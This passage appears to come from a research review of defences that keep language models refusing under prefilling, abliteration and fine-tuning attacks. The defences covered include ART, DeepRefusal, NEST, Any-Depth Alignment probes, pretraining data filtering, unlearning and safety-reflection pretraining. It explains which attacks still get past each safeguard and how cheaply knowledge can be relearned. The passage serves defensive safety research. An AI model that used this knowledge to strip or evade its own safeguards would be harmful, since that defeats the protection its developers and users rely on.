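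A developer that releases the weights can't dictate either. For this case, Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates abliteration during training. The program computes a refusal direction for every layer and tries deleting each one from its layer's weights. It keeps the edit that lowers the loss on harmful answers the most, which gives edited weights $\tilde\theta$. Two losses then drive the update:

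$$L_{\text{AR}} = -\log\big(C_{\tilde\theta}(y^-)+\varepsilon\big), \qquad L_{\text{ret}} = C_\theta(y^+)$$

Here *C* is the ordinary next-token loss, $y^-$ is a harmful answer, $y^+$ is an acceptable one and ε is a small constant. Minimising the first loss makes harmful answers less likely in the edited model, while minimising the second keeps acceptable answers likely in the unedited one. The slope of the first loss is −1/(*C* + ε), which is about ten times as steep when *C* for the harmful answer is 0.5 as when it is 5. The training signal is therefore strongest where abliteration still succeeds. ART computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones, as TAR does with simulated fine-tuning attacks.

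Kuo and colleagues tested ART on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, alone and on top of two defences against fine-tuning. The fine-tuning attack used 1,000 examples, of which 100 were harmful.

| Defence | ASR, fine-tuning | ASR, abliteration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6% | 78% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

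ART alone made abliteration less effective but did not protect against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it kept nearly all of its benefit and slightly improved TAR's. Adding ART to SEAM, however, left the model more vulnerable to abliteration than ART alone did. Even with the best combination, an attacker who can choose the attack method succeeds at least two-thirds of the time.

The prefilling results come from a much smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, and no model in these experiments was tested against both prefilling and fine-tuning. When Kuo and colleagues prefilled the same generic opening as in their other tests, ART reduced the ASR from 20% to 5%, and TAR with ART reduced it to 1%. Abliteration combined with the prefill still succeeded 67% of the time against ART and 56% against TAR with ART.

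Some of ART's benefit on Gemma may come from making the model more cautious in general. In one test, the model refused none of the harmless requests before ART and 11% of them after. But adding ART to the TAR model lowered its rate of needless refusals from 13.5% to 5%.

### Training with the refusal direction removed at random

ART makes harmful answers unlikely after an edit to one layer. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, instead train the model to produce a refusal even while parts of its refusal signal are missing. Their method, DeepRefusal, calculates a single refusal direction $\hat r$ from the original model and keeps it fixed. During training, it changes the activation *h* at layer ℓ and token *t* to

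$$h' = h - Q_\ell M_{\ell,t}\,\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}h$$

The variables *Q* and *M* are random, each equal to 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. The deletion happens only when both are 1, so at the chosen setting of *p* = 0.5 it affects about a quarter of the layer-token combinations.

The training data also includes safety recovery examples, in which the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer are followed by a refusal. The model has to write that refusal without the full use of its refusal direction. Harmless conversations in the data help it stay useful. The whole process took about 45 minutes on one graphics processor. The developer only needs to control training before release.

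The researchers tested the two parts of the training separately on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for prefilling and for two attacks that delete a refusal direction while the model runs. One attack calculates this direction from the defended model, and the other from the original model.

| Training | Prefilling | Deletion, defended model's direction | Deletion, original direction |
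| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.8% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.0% | 77.7% | 76.6% |
| Random deletion, no recovery examples | 83.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal (both) | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.6% | 1.2% | 48.0% |

Training on recovery examples almost eliminated the weakness to prefilling, and training with random deletion almost eliminated the weakness to deletion. Both weaknesses let an attacker get past a refusal, but fixing either one gave almost no protection against the other. A model that is robust throughout an answer can still depend on one internal direction to refuse.

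A defender should also test with the original model's direction, because an attacker who can download the defended model can often download the original too. In the last row, representation rerouting looked robust when the researchers calculated a new direction from the defended model, but the original direction still worked almost half the time.

DeepRefusal was less effective on some other models and attacks. Deleting the direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama-2-7B. On Mistral-7B, an attack that disguises requests as programming tasks succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% before the training. In a separate run on Llama-3 with the same *p*, deletion succeeded 3.3% of the time instead of 0.2%, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

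The method also lowered Llama-3's score on MT-Bench from 6.9 to 5.9 out of 10, though its general knowledge and mathematics scores changed less. The model needlessly refused 28.5% of harmless but sensitive requests, compared with 20% when *p* was 0 and 49.5% when the direction was always missing during training.

Xie and colleagues exclude fine-tuning attacks from their work, so they did not test DeepRefusal against harmful or harmless fine-tuning. The closest available evidence comes from ReFAT, which also simulates abliteration during training and gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct almost no protection against malicious fine-tuning in *TAMPERBENCH*. DeepRefusal may do better because it adds recovery examples, but recovery training alone gave Llama-2 only limited protection against fine-tuning on harmful answers.

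### Methods that faced only harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data is a much weaker test than fine-tuning on harmful answers because it does not directly reward compliance with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model, for example, stayed mostly safe after fine-tuning on harmless data but not after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* proposes a method called targeted completion, which tries to finish the training of later tokens. It first looks for tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does. At each position in a harmful answer, it compares the two models' scores and selects the 100 tokens with the largest differences $s_{\text{base}}(v)-s_{\text{aligned}}(v)$. If *M* is this set, the penalty during training is

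$$L_{\text{completion}} = \lambda\sum_{v\in M}s_\theta(v)^2$$

which pulls the new model's scores for those tokens towards zero. The full objective adds this penalty to a distillation loss, which trains the new model to imitate a teacher's probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{distillation}} + \alpha L_{\text{completion}}, \qquad s_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,s_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,s_{\text{base}}$$

The teacher amplifies the differences between the aligned and base models by a fifth. The distillation uses mathematics problems to preserve ordinary abilities, and the penalty uses 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. A developer needs both the base model and the aligned one to use this method.

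The selected tokens are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Their existence doesn't prove that safety training was incomplete. Probabilities add up to 1, so if two models differ, each must give some tokens a higher probability than the other does. More of the selected tokens appear at the start of an answer, where safety training has changed the model most.

A decoding experiment gives better support for the idea. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers lowered the scores of these tokens at every step, in proportion to the difference between the models. The success rate of a four-token prefill fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little loss of general ability. The adjustment is zero wherever the two models agree, so some useful difference must have remained after the prefill. Safety training had probably affected the later tokens slightly, and amplifying that effect was enough to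 bring back a refusal. However, this version requires running two models side by side, and the defender must control the decoding.

Targeted completion is meant to build the same effect into the weights. For the prefilling test in the next table, the model was given an entire short compliant opening. For the fine-tuning test, it was trained with LoRA for one pass through the Dolly dataset. Each column shows the rate of harmful answers first without targeted completion, then with it.

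| Model | Prefilling | Plain requests after fine-tuning on Dolly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% → 0.5% | 21.4% → 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% → 14.8% | 25.3% → 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% → 44.3% | 24.7% → 13.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% → 16.4% | 10.7% → 4.7% |

Protection against prefilling varies a lot between models, possibly because the penalty makes certain tokens less likely without specifying what the model should write instead, whereas a recovery example supplies the refusal. In the only direct comparison, on Llama-2, recovery training did about as well as targeted completion, with an ASR of 0.8% under prefilling. Both methods had an ASR of 4.4% after fine-tuning on Dolly, so targeted completion showed no advantage in durability over recovery training, which is known to fail after training on harmful answers.

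The researchers also used targeted completion to repair models after fine-tuning. They first trained the damaged model to resemble the original aligned model on mathematics problems, then applied the usual method. For Llama-3.1, this reduced harmful answers to plain requests from 25.5% to 1.0%. After the repair, the attack success rate in a prefilling test was 44.5%, compared with 47.4% before any fine-tuning and about 70% with three other protective methods. The repair restored roughly the original level of robustness to prefilling, which was already poor. It also requires someone to retrain the customer's copy, which an attacker would have no reason to do.

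In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to 1,000 harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that a stock refusal is easy to learn but also easy to overwrite, because it has little connection to the request or to the model's usual way of writing.

To test this, they compared the gradients from different answers to the same four harmful requests. In the model's output layer, the gradient's size was 58.6 for a fixed refusal and 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence, but only 7.3 for natural explanations written for each request. The model seems to learn a stock refusal much as it would memorise an arbitrary sentence. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of natural wording from that of length or relevance to the request.

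Their method, Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets (NEST), replaces stock refusals with explanations of why a request is harmful and suggestions for something safer. They measure how natural an answer *r* to a request *x* is by its perplexity under the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\text{PPL}(r)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_t\log\pi_0(r_t\mid x,r_{<t})\right)$$

For example, a perplexity of 4 means the model gave the tokens a geometric average probability of 25%. Lower perplexity was associated with a smaller loss of safety during later training. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 in the separate experiments but only 0.28 when the researchers pooled them.

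In the supervised version, an instruction-tuned model writes the explanations, and a base model learns from them with the ordinary SFT loss. For DPO, the model being trained writes 50 candidate answers to each request. One scoring model gives each candidate a helpfulness reward *R*, and another gives it a harm cost *C*, which is negative for a safe answer. From the safe candidates, NEST prefers the one that minimises

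$$R(y)\,C(y)$$

Suppose a short refusal has a reward of 0.2 and a cost of −2, while a safe explanation has a reward of 1.5 and a cost of −1.5. Their products are −0.4 and −2.25, so NEST chooses the explanation. If any candidate is unsafe, DPO trains the model to avoid the least safe one.

For the supervised version, the researchers trained three base models on 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 harmless ones. They then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 harmless examples from Alpaca. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that got harmful answers before and after this second stage.

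| Model | Stock refusals | Answers from an ordinary chat model | NEST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 46.5% → 63.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 18.3% → 73.2% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 37.7% → 68.7% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

NEST had the lowest rate of harmful answers on every model, both before and after the fine-tuning. But on Qwen, the fine-tuning raised that rate by 30 percentage points with NEST, compared with 17 with the chat model's answers and 26 with stock refusals. On Mistral, the increase was also larger with NEST than with the chat model's answers. NEST had the smallest increase only on Llama. The claim that natural refusals last longer is therefore weaker than the final percentages suggest, since some of NEST's advantage came from starting at a lower rate.

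A second test on Llama used mathematics problems for the later training. The refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with NEST and from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals, which is evidence that NEST preserves refusals better on that model. The advantage was small with DPO, where the three NEST models gave harmful answers 2 to 4 percentage points less often after the harmless fine-tuning than models trained with ordinary preference pairs.

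Combining NEST with recovery examples could in principle cover prefilling as well, but when the researchers tried it, the models became less safe on plain requests. Before the later fine-tuning, Llama gave harmful answers 63.8% of the time with the combination and 35.1% with NEST alone. Afterwards, the rates were 79.5% and 60.6%. The researchers suggest that putting harmful text before a refusal can encourage unsafe answers. Qi and colleagues did not have this problem, perhaps because they started with a chat model that already refused reliably.

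In the prefilling test, which covered only the DPO models and one fixed opening, NEST lowered the average harm score on all three models. The researchers leave harmful fine-tuning for future work, and the results after harmless fine-tuning give little reason to expect that NEST would withstand it.

### Checking for harm while the model writes

Any-Depth Alignment (ADA) leaves the model's weights unchanged. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues noticed that a chat model's judgment about harm is easiest to detect at the assistant header, the formatting tokens that mark the start of its turn. During ordinary safety training, refusals come directly after this header. Inserting the header again in the middle of a harmful answer often makes the model switch to a refusal.

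The first version of ADA, called Rethinking, uses this behaviour directly. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the program copies the conversation, adds the header to the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens there. If these contain a refusal, the program shows the refusal and stops the original answer. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original answer continues. Rethinking uses shallow safety alignment by returning the model to the position where it has learned to refuse.

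The second version reads the hidden state, which is the vector of internal activations, at the inserted header. A linear probe, a simple classifier with one weight for each number in that vector, then estimates whether the answer is harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h_{\text{header}}+b)$$

The vector *w* and the number *b* come from training the probe on about 600,000 examples, taken every 25 tokens from harmful and harmless answers. On validation data, the probe was more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. Probes that read the most recent token of the answer did considerably worse.

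After a 500-token harmful prefill, Gemma-2-9B with Rethinking refused between 79% and 94% of requests on four benchmarks. With the probe, it refused at least 99.7%, and the probe continued to work at 2,500 tokens. With recovery training instead, the model refused only about half the time at that depth. Rethinking also raised the refusal rate of a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4, to more than 95% under prefills of the same length.

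The probe may work somewhat less well against prefilling than its results suggest. The harmful answers in its training data came from a fine-tuned GPT model, as did those in the prefilling tests, so the probe could have learned to recognise that model's style. Style can't explain all of the probe's success, because the probe also reduced the average success rate of four jailbreak attacks on Gemma from more than 50% to 2%, and Gemma itself wrote the harmful answers in those attacks.

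The researchers then tested ADA against both kinds of attack at once by fine-tuning the models with LoRA and prefilling their answers. After 1,000 updates on Alpaca, the probe still stopped more than 99% of Gemma's harmful answers that began with a 100-token prefill. Fifty such updates had undone most of the protection that recovery training gave the same model. Refusal rates with the probe remained at about 90% for Gemma-2 and close to 100% for Llama-2 after fine-tuning on harmful answers.

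This agrees with the finding by Tian and colleagues that a model can comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning while its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. The probe uses that information even though the rest of the network no longer acts on it. But the fine-tuning used a single low learning rate and was meant to make the model comply, not to fool the probe. An attacker who knew about the probe might include training examples that alter the hidden state at the header, and these experiments don't measure how well that would work.

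Frequent checks could also stop harmless answers by mistake. On eight sets of harmless questions, the probe raised an alarm during at most 1.8% of Gemma's answers, and the researchers counted any alarm as a refusal. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, even in long answers, while a separate 8-billion-parameter safety model took nearly half a second to check a 10,000-token answer. One such model, IBM's Granite Guardian, caught between 96% and 100% of the 500-token prefills, so the probe's main advantage over the best alternatives is speed.

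ADA works only where the defender runs the decoding. The probe also needs access to the hidden states, whereas Rethinking only needs to insert the header. This suits a provider that hosts customers' fine-tuned models, since the provider can check every answer without controlling how the customer trained the model. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the checks, leaving the model as vulnerable as before. Even on a provider's own system, some harmful text may reach the user before a check stops the answer.

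### What each method faced

The table gives the ASR or the rate of harmful answers, except for Any-Depth Alignment, where it gives refusal rates and higher is better. Arrows point from the undefended model's result to the defended model's result.

| Method | Prefilling | Refusal direction deleted | Fine-tuning | What the defender must control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recovery training and constrained loss | 2.8% to 4.5%, before fine-tuning | not tested | harmful data: 3.0% to 12.7% | the original training and every fine-tuning run |
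| ART | 20% → 5% (Gemma-3-1B) | 99% → 65% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 10% harmful data: 76.6% → 76.8% (Llama-3.1-8B) | training before release |
| TAR and ART | 20% → 1% (Gemma-3-1B) | 99% → 67% (Llama-3.1-8B) | 10% harmful data: 76.6% → 43.0% (Llama-3.1-8B) | training before release |
| DeepRefusal | 86.8% → 0.4% (Llama-3-8B) | 92.5% → 0.2% (Llama-3-8B) | not tested | training before release |
| Targeted completion | 0.5% to 44.3% on four models | not tested | harmless data only: 4.4% to 13.8% | training before release |
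| NEST | lower harm scores with one opening, DPO models only | not tested | harmless data only: 58.7% to 70.1%, SFT models | training before release |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | at least 99.7% refused (Gemma-2-9B) | not tested | harmful data, then a prefill: about 90% and 100% refused | decoding, for every answer |

The models, openings and judges differ too much for these figures to rank the methods. DeepRefusal has the best results for a model with published weights, but no result for fine-tuning. Of the methods that need only training before release, only ART and its combination with TAR were tested against fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples. The lower ASR of the two was 43%, after an attack in which 90% of the training examples were harmless.

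## Changing pretraining or removing harmful knowledge

Instead of trying to stop a model from using harmful knowledge, a developer could filter it out of the pretraining data or remove it from the finished model. Filtering holds up better under fine-tuning, but an attacker can still teach the model the missing material, sometimes for less than 100 dollars of computing, or put it in the prompt. A developer could also train the model from the start to check text for harm. A model trained this way resisted short prefills, but it resisted fine-tuning on harmful answers only when a provider added some examples to the fine-tuning data and changed how conversations were formatted afterwards.

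### The argument from missing knowledge

A prefill supplies the first few words of an answer, and a fine-tuning attack can work with ten examples. Neither is enough to teach a model how to make a weapon, so these attacks must draw out knowledge the model already has. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in place and trains the model not to share it. A model that lacked the knowledge should therefore resist both attacks. Kuo and colleagues similarly warn that safeguards that leave the knowledge in place remain vulnerable to simple attacks.

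To see where this argument might fail, split the chance of harm into two factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{model tries to help}) \times P(\text{help is accurate and useful} \mid \text{it tries})$$

Refusal training makes a model less likely to attempt a harmful task, and prefilling, abliteration and fine-tuning make it more likely to do so again. Removing harmful knowledge makes the model less likely to succeed when it does attempt the task. If only 2% of its attempts would be useful to an attacker, an attacker who makes it comply every time still succeeds only 2% of the time.

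The claim that the knowledge comes from pretraining is well supported. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites several studies that found models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. The claim also fits the early attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which ten examples were enough to make the model answer hundreds of harmful requests that the examples didn't cover.

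The conclusion is less certain. Fine-tuning can teach a model the missing knowledge as well as make it comply with harmful requests, and anyone who has a document that was left out of the training data can paste it into the prompt. Many harmful requests also need no special knowledge, such as writing a threatening letter or a false news story, which almost any language model is capable of.

### What fine-tuning does to unlearning

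RMU, one of the most widely tested unlearning methods, pushes a finished model's activations on the unwanted subject towards a random vector while keeping its activations on other text roughly the same. Che and colleagues showed that one gradient step could undo much of the effect of most unlearning methods they tried, and later results are no better.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restores most of the hazardous capabilities of a model treated with RMU. Ten unrelated examples can't have taught the model the hazardous material, so the model must have retained it. This is good evidence that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly hides knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which recovery rates exceeded 88%, and notes that harmless fine-tuning can also undo unlearning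 by accident.

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) proposes a method called K-FADE and compares it with older ones after 200 steps of fine-tuning. K-FADE held up best when the fine-tuning text came from Wikipedia, but fine-tuning on documents related to the removed subject still undid the removal, and none of the methods was robust. However, a provider can save the change that K-FADE made to the weights and add it again after a customer's fine-tuning. Re-adding the change lowered the model's score on hazardous biology even when the fine-tuning data came from the removed material itself. This doesn't protect weights that have been downloaded, because whoever fine-tunes them can leave the change out.

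### Filtering the pretraining data

If a subject is hard to remove from a trained model, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their strict filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a small classifier to put back some harmless documents in the last stage of training.

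The strict filter lowered accuracy on 868 multiple-choice questions about the removed subject from 43.2% to 34.7%, where guessing would give 25%. These questions exclude any that other models could answer from the choices alone. When the filtered models had to score each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much of this training as defences added after pretraining did. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't raise the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. Unrelated text can restore suppressed knowledge but can't teach a model something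 it never learned, so filtering seems to have done more than suppress the knowledge.

These were base models with no training to refuse, and the tests measured knowledge rather than compliance. The input attacks used example questions with answers, or GCG suffixes, but not prefills. The experiments therefore don't test the argument's prediction that a prefill would extract little from such a model, though the prediction is probably right for answers that depend on the missing facts.

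### How much training brings the knowledge back

Other researchers have removed a subject from a model's knowledge and measured how many tokens of fine-tuning the model needs before it predicts text on that subject as well as an unfiltered model does. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects, from models with up to about a billion parameters.

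| Safeguard | Tokens to relearn biology, Shilov and colleagues | Tokens to relearn medicine, Glarou and Jaggi |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU unlearning | 13 million | 0.15 million (on a filtered model) |
| Filtering whole documents | 85 to 92 million | 0.10 million |
| Filtering single tokens | not tested | 0.23 million |
| Knowledge localisation | 92 million | not tested |
| Suppression during pretraining | not tested | 2.09 million |

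Knowledge localisation reserves a few parts of the network for the unwanted subject, in this case biology. During training, text that a classifier labels as biology can change only those parts, and the developer deletes them at the end. A model trained this way relearned biology no more slowly than the strictly filtered model, but the method is less affected by labelling mistakes. When the classifier misses a biology article, much of what the model learns from it still tends to end up in the deleted parts.

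Suppression adds a second step to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the program takes one step that makes the model worse at predicting medical documents. In simplified form, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{med}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{med}}$ is the loss on medical text, η is the ordinary learning rate and *c* sets the strength. In the largest model, this multiplied the fine-tuning needed by 20 compared with filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. By the end of a longer attack, the suppressed model did about as well on medical questions as one trained with token filtering.

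The two columns of the table aren't comparable. Glarou and Jaggi's attack ends when the model matches an unfiltered model, trained mostly on educational web pages, at predicting medical papers. A model might reach that level partly by learning the style of medical papers, which would explain why so few tokens were enough.

Estimates of how much better filtering is than unlearning also vary. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that a model trained with the unwanted tokens removed needed 13 times as many tokens to relearn medicine as an unlearned model with 1.8 billion parameters. A model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many. Shilov and colleagues' figures imply a ratio of about seven for document filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues report more than ten against different post-training defences. Filtering did better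 in all three studies, but a developer can't assume a tenfold gain.

Even a large gain in robustness to fine-tuning may leave the attack cheap. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored performance on viral sequences and mutations, and cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. The researchers also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing.

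Both estimates assume that the attacker already has suitable data, but O'Brien and colleagues consider getting that data the real obstacle. They note that their test questions and datasets cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and that genuinely dangerous material may be harder to collect. If so, filtering protects best against people who have neither the data nor the expertise to find it, who are also the people an unfiltered model would help most.

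### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A model can get missing information from its prompt as well as from fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, showing that they could use facts they hadn't learned in training.

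Circuit breaking, by contrast, made models bad at using the abstract, but fine-tuning soon undid it. Models with both defences were bad at using the abstract and still hard to fine-tune. But every defence, including the combination, failed when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract. Combining fine-tuning with a prefill poses the same problem for an open-weight model.

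O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help, which limits how much this attack adds. The argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less reassuring for a task that requires combining many papers, or for an AI agent that can search for them itself.

### Harm that needs no missing facts

Filtering works less well when the aim is to prevent a kind of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the developers of SafeLM, a project that filters and rewrites unsafe pretraining data. One was pretrained on ordinary data and the other on data without toxic and harmful text. Versions of the filtered model were, on average, only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and they were much more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of compliance.

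O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can block precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, because a model can put those together from ordinary text. They also cite work suggesting that a model may need to have seen some harmful behaviour to avoid it.

However, removing knowledge needn't make a model worse at refusing. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. At least with token filtering, then, a developer can reduce both a model's harmful knowledge and the chance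 that it complies with a harmful request.

Removing harmful knowledge is also difficult because a model can work out harmful facts from harmless ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Beyond Safe Data*, using an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects. In their setup, it is harmless to state that a particular drug causes heart failure, because a doctor might need to know that, but harmful to name a drug when asked for something that causes heart failure.

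Li and colleagues removed all the text that presented facts in the harmful direction and trained a small model on the rest. The model refused direct requests, but it still gave a correct harmful answer 30.6% of the time when its response was prefilled with one word. Fine-tuning on harmless examples raised the rate on plain requests to 43.2%. The model could use facts in the harmful direction after learning them only in the other. Rewriting the harmful text as warnings instead of removing it led to higher rates, 43.0% with the prefill and 62.0% after fine-tuning.

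When the researchers removed every mention of a harmful effect, the success rates of both prefilling and fine-tuning attacks fell almost to zero. This supports the argument from missing knowledge and is the closest available test of it. But accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%, partly because some of them were about side effects. The fine-tuning data was also harmless, so it never taught the model the missing facts.

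### Pretraining with safety reflections

Since removing harmful text didn't prevent harmful answers, Li and colleagues tried teaching the model to recognize them. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining (SRP), splits each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words, usually ending at a sentence boundary. A small safety classifier labels each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. A program inserts the label right after the segment, between two markers. After an unsafe label, it also adds the token that ends a text, so the model learns to stop there.

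The model learns to predict these verdicts along with the rest of the text, so checking for harm becomes part of how it writes. The researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens. They then taught it to follow instructions using answers that contained the same kind of verdicts and began with one on the user's request.

The SRP paper tested prefilling by supplying the first 20 characters of a harmful answer to each of 330 requests and counting how often the model went on to comply. The model complied 7.5% of the time with SRP, compared with 64.2% for a model with ordinary pretraining and safety training and 60.9% for SafeLM. When SRP worked, the model typically continued the harmful sentence for a few words, classified it as unsafe and stopped.

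Both stages of training mattered. The rate was 65.5% with reflections only in pretraining, no better than the ordinary model's, and 17.7% with reflections only in the later training. In a smaller model, the rate was 21% with checks every 100 words and 27% to 39% with checks further apart.

The twenty-character prefill was short, at about four or five tokens. The reflection also helps only if the model writes it, and someone who controls the decoding could prevent that. GPT-OSS had a similar weakness, because its protection disappeared when attackers skipped its reasoning.

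### The conditions of the fine-tuning tests

SRP's results after fine-tuning look just as strong at first. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each model on either grade-school mathematics or harmful answers, then sent it plain harmful requests. SRP's attack success rate (ASR) was 0% after training on mathematics and 7% after training on harmful answers. The ordinary model and SafeLM both exceeded 75% after training on harmful answers. SafeLM still exceeded 60% with a decoding method its developers designed to avoid toxic output.

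But the person doing the fine-tuning didn't have full control. For every model, the researchers mixed about 30 examples from its original instruction training into the new data. SRP's examples contained reflections, so fine-tuning continued to train the model to check its answers. The researchers also changed SRP's chat template, the fixed text that formats a conversation for the model. They fine-tuned with a standard template, but for testing they added the marker that opens a reflection to the end of it, which in effect prefilled every answer with the start of a safety check.

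When the researchers removed both measures, SRP's ASR rose from 0% to 20.75% after fine-tuning on mathematics and from 7% to 79.5% after fine-tuning on harmful answers. The 79.5% is about as high as the other models' ASRs, although those models still had the 30 extra examples. Nearly all of SRP's resistance to harmful fine-tuning therefore depended on the two measures. Because the researchers removed both at once, it's unclear which mattered more.

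A provider can impose both measures on its customers at almost no cost, and Li and colleagues designed the method for that setting. But someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the extra examples and use any template. The researchers acknowledge that SRP does not yet solve the problem of fine-tuning open models.

Pretraining helped within the provider's setting. A model that learned to write reflections only in later training kept the habit under harmless fine-tuning, but soon lost it as training on harmful answers went on. A model that had also practised reflections throughout pretraining kept the habit for longer. But the researchers didn't prefill the fine-tuned models' answers, so it isn't known whether SRP would withstand both attacks together.

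Li and colleagues also tried a version in which each reflection includes a short hint about what the text will say next. This version resisted prefilling better, with a compliance rate of 0.3% compared with 7.5% for ordinary SRP. But after fine-tuning on mathematics without the provider's measures, its ASR was 33.5%, compared with 20.75% for ordinary SRP. The hints therefore did not make the model safer after harmless fine-tuning, and may have made it less safe.
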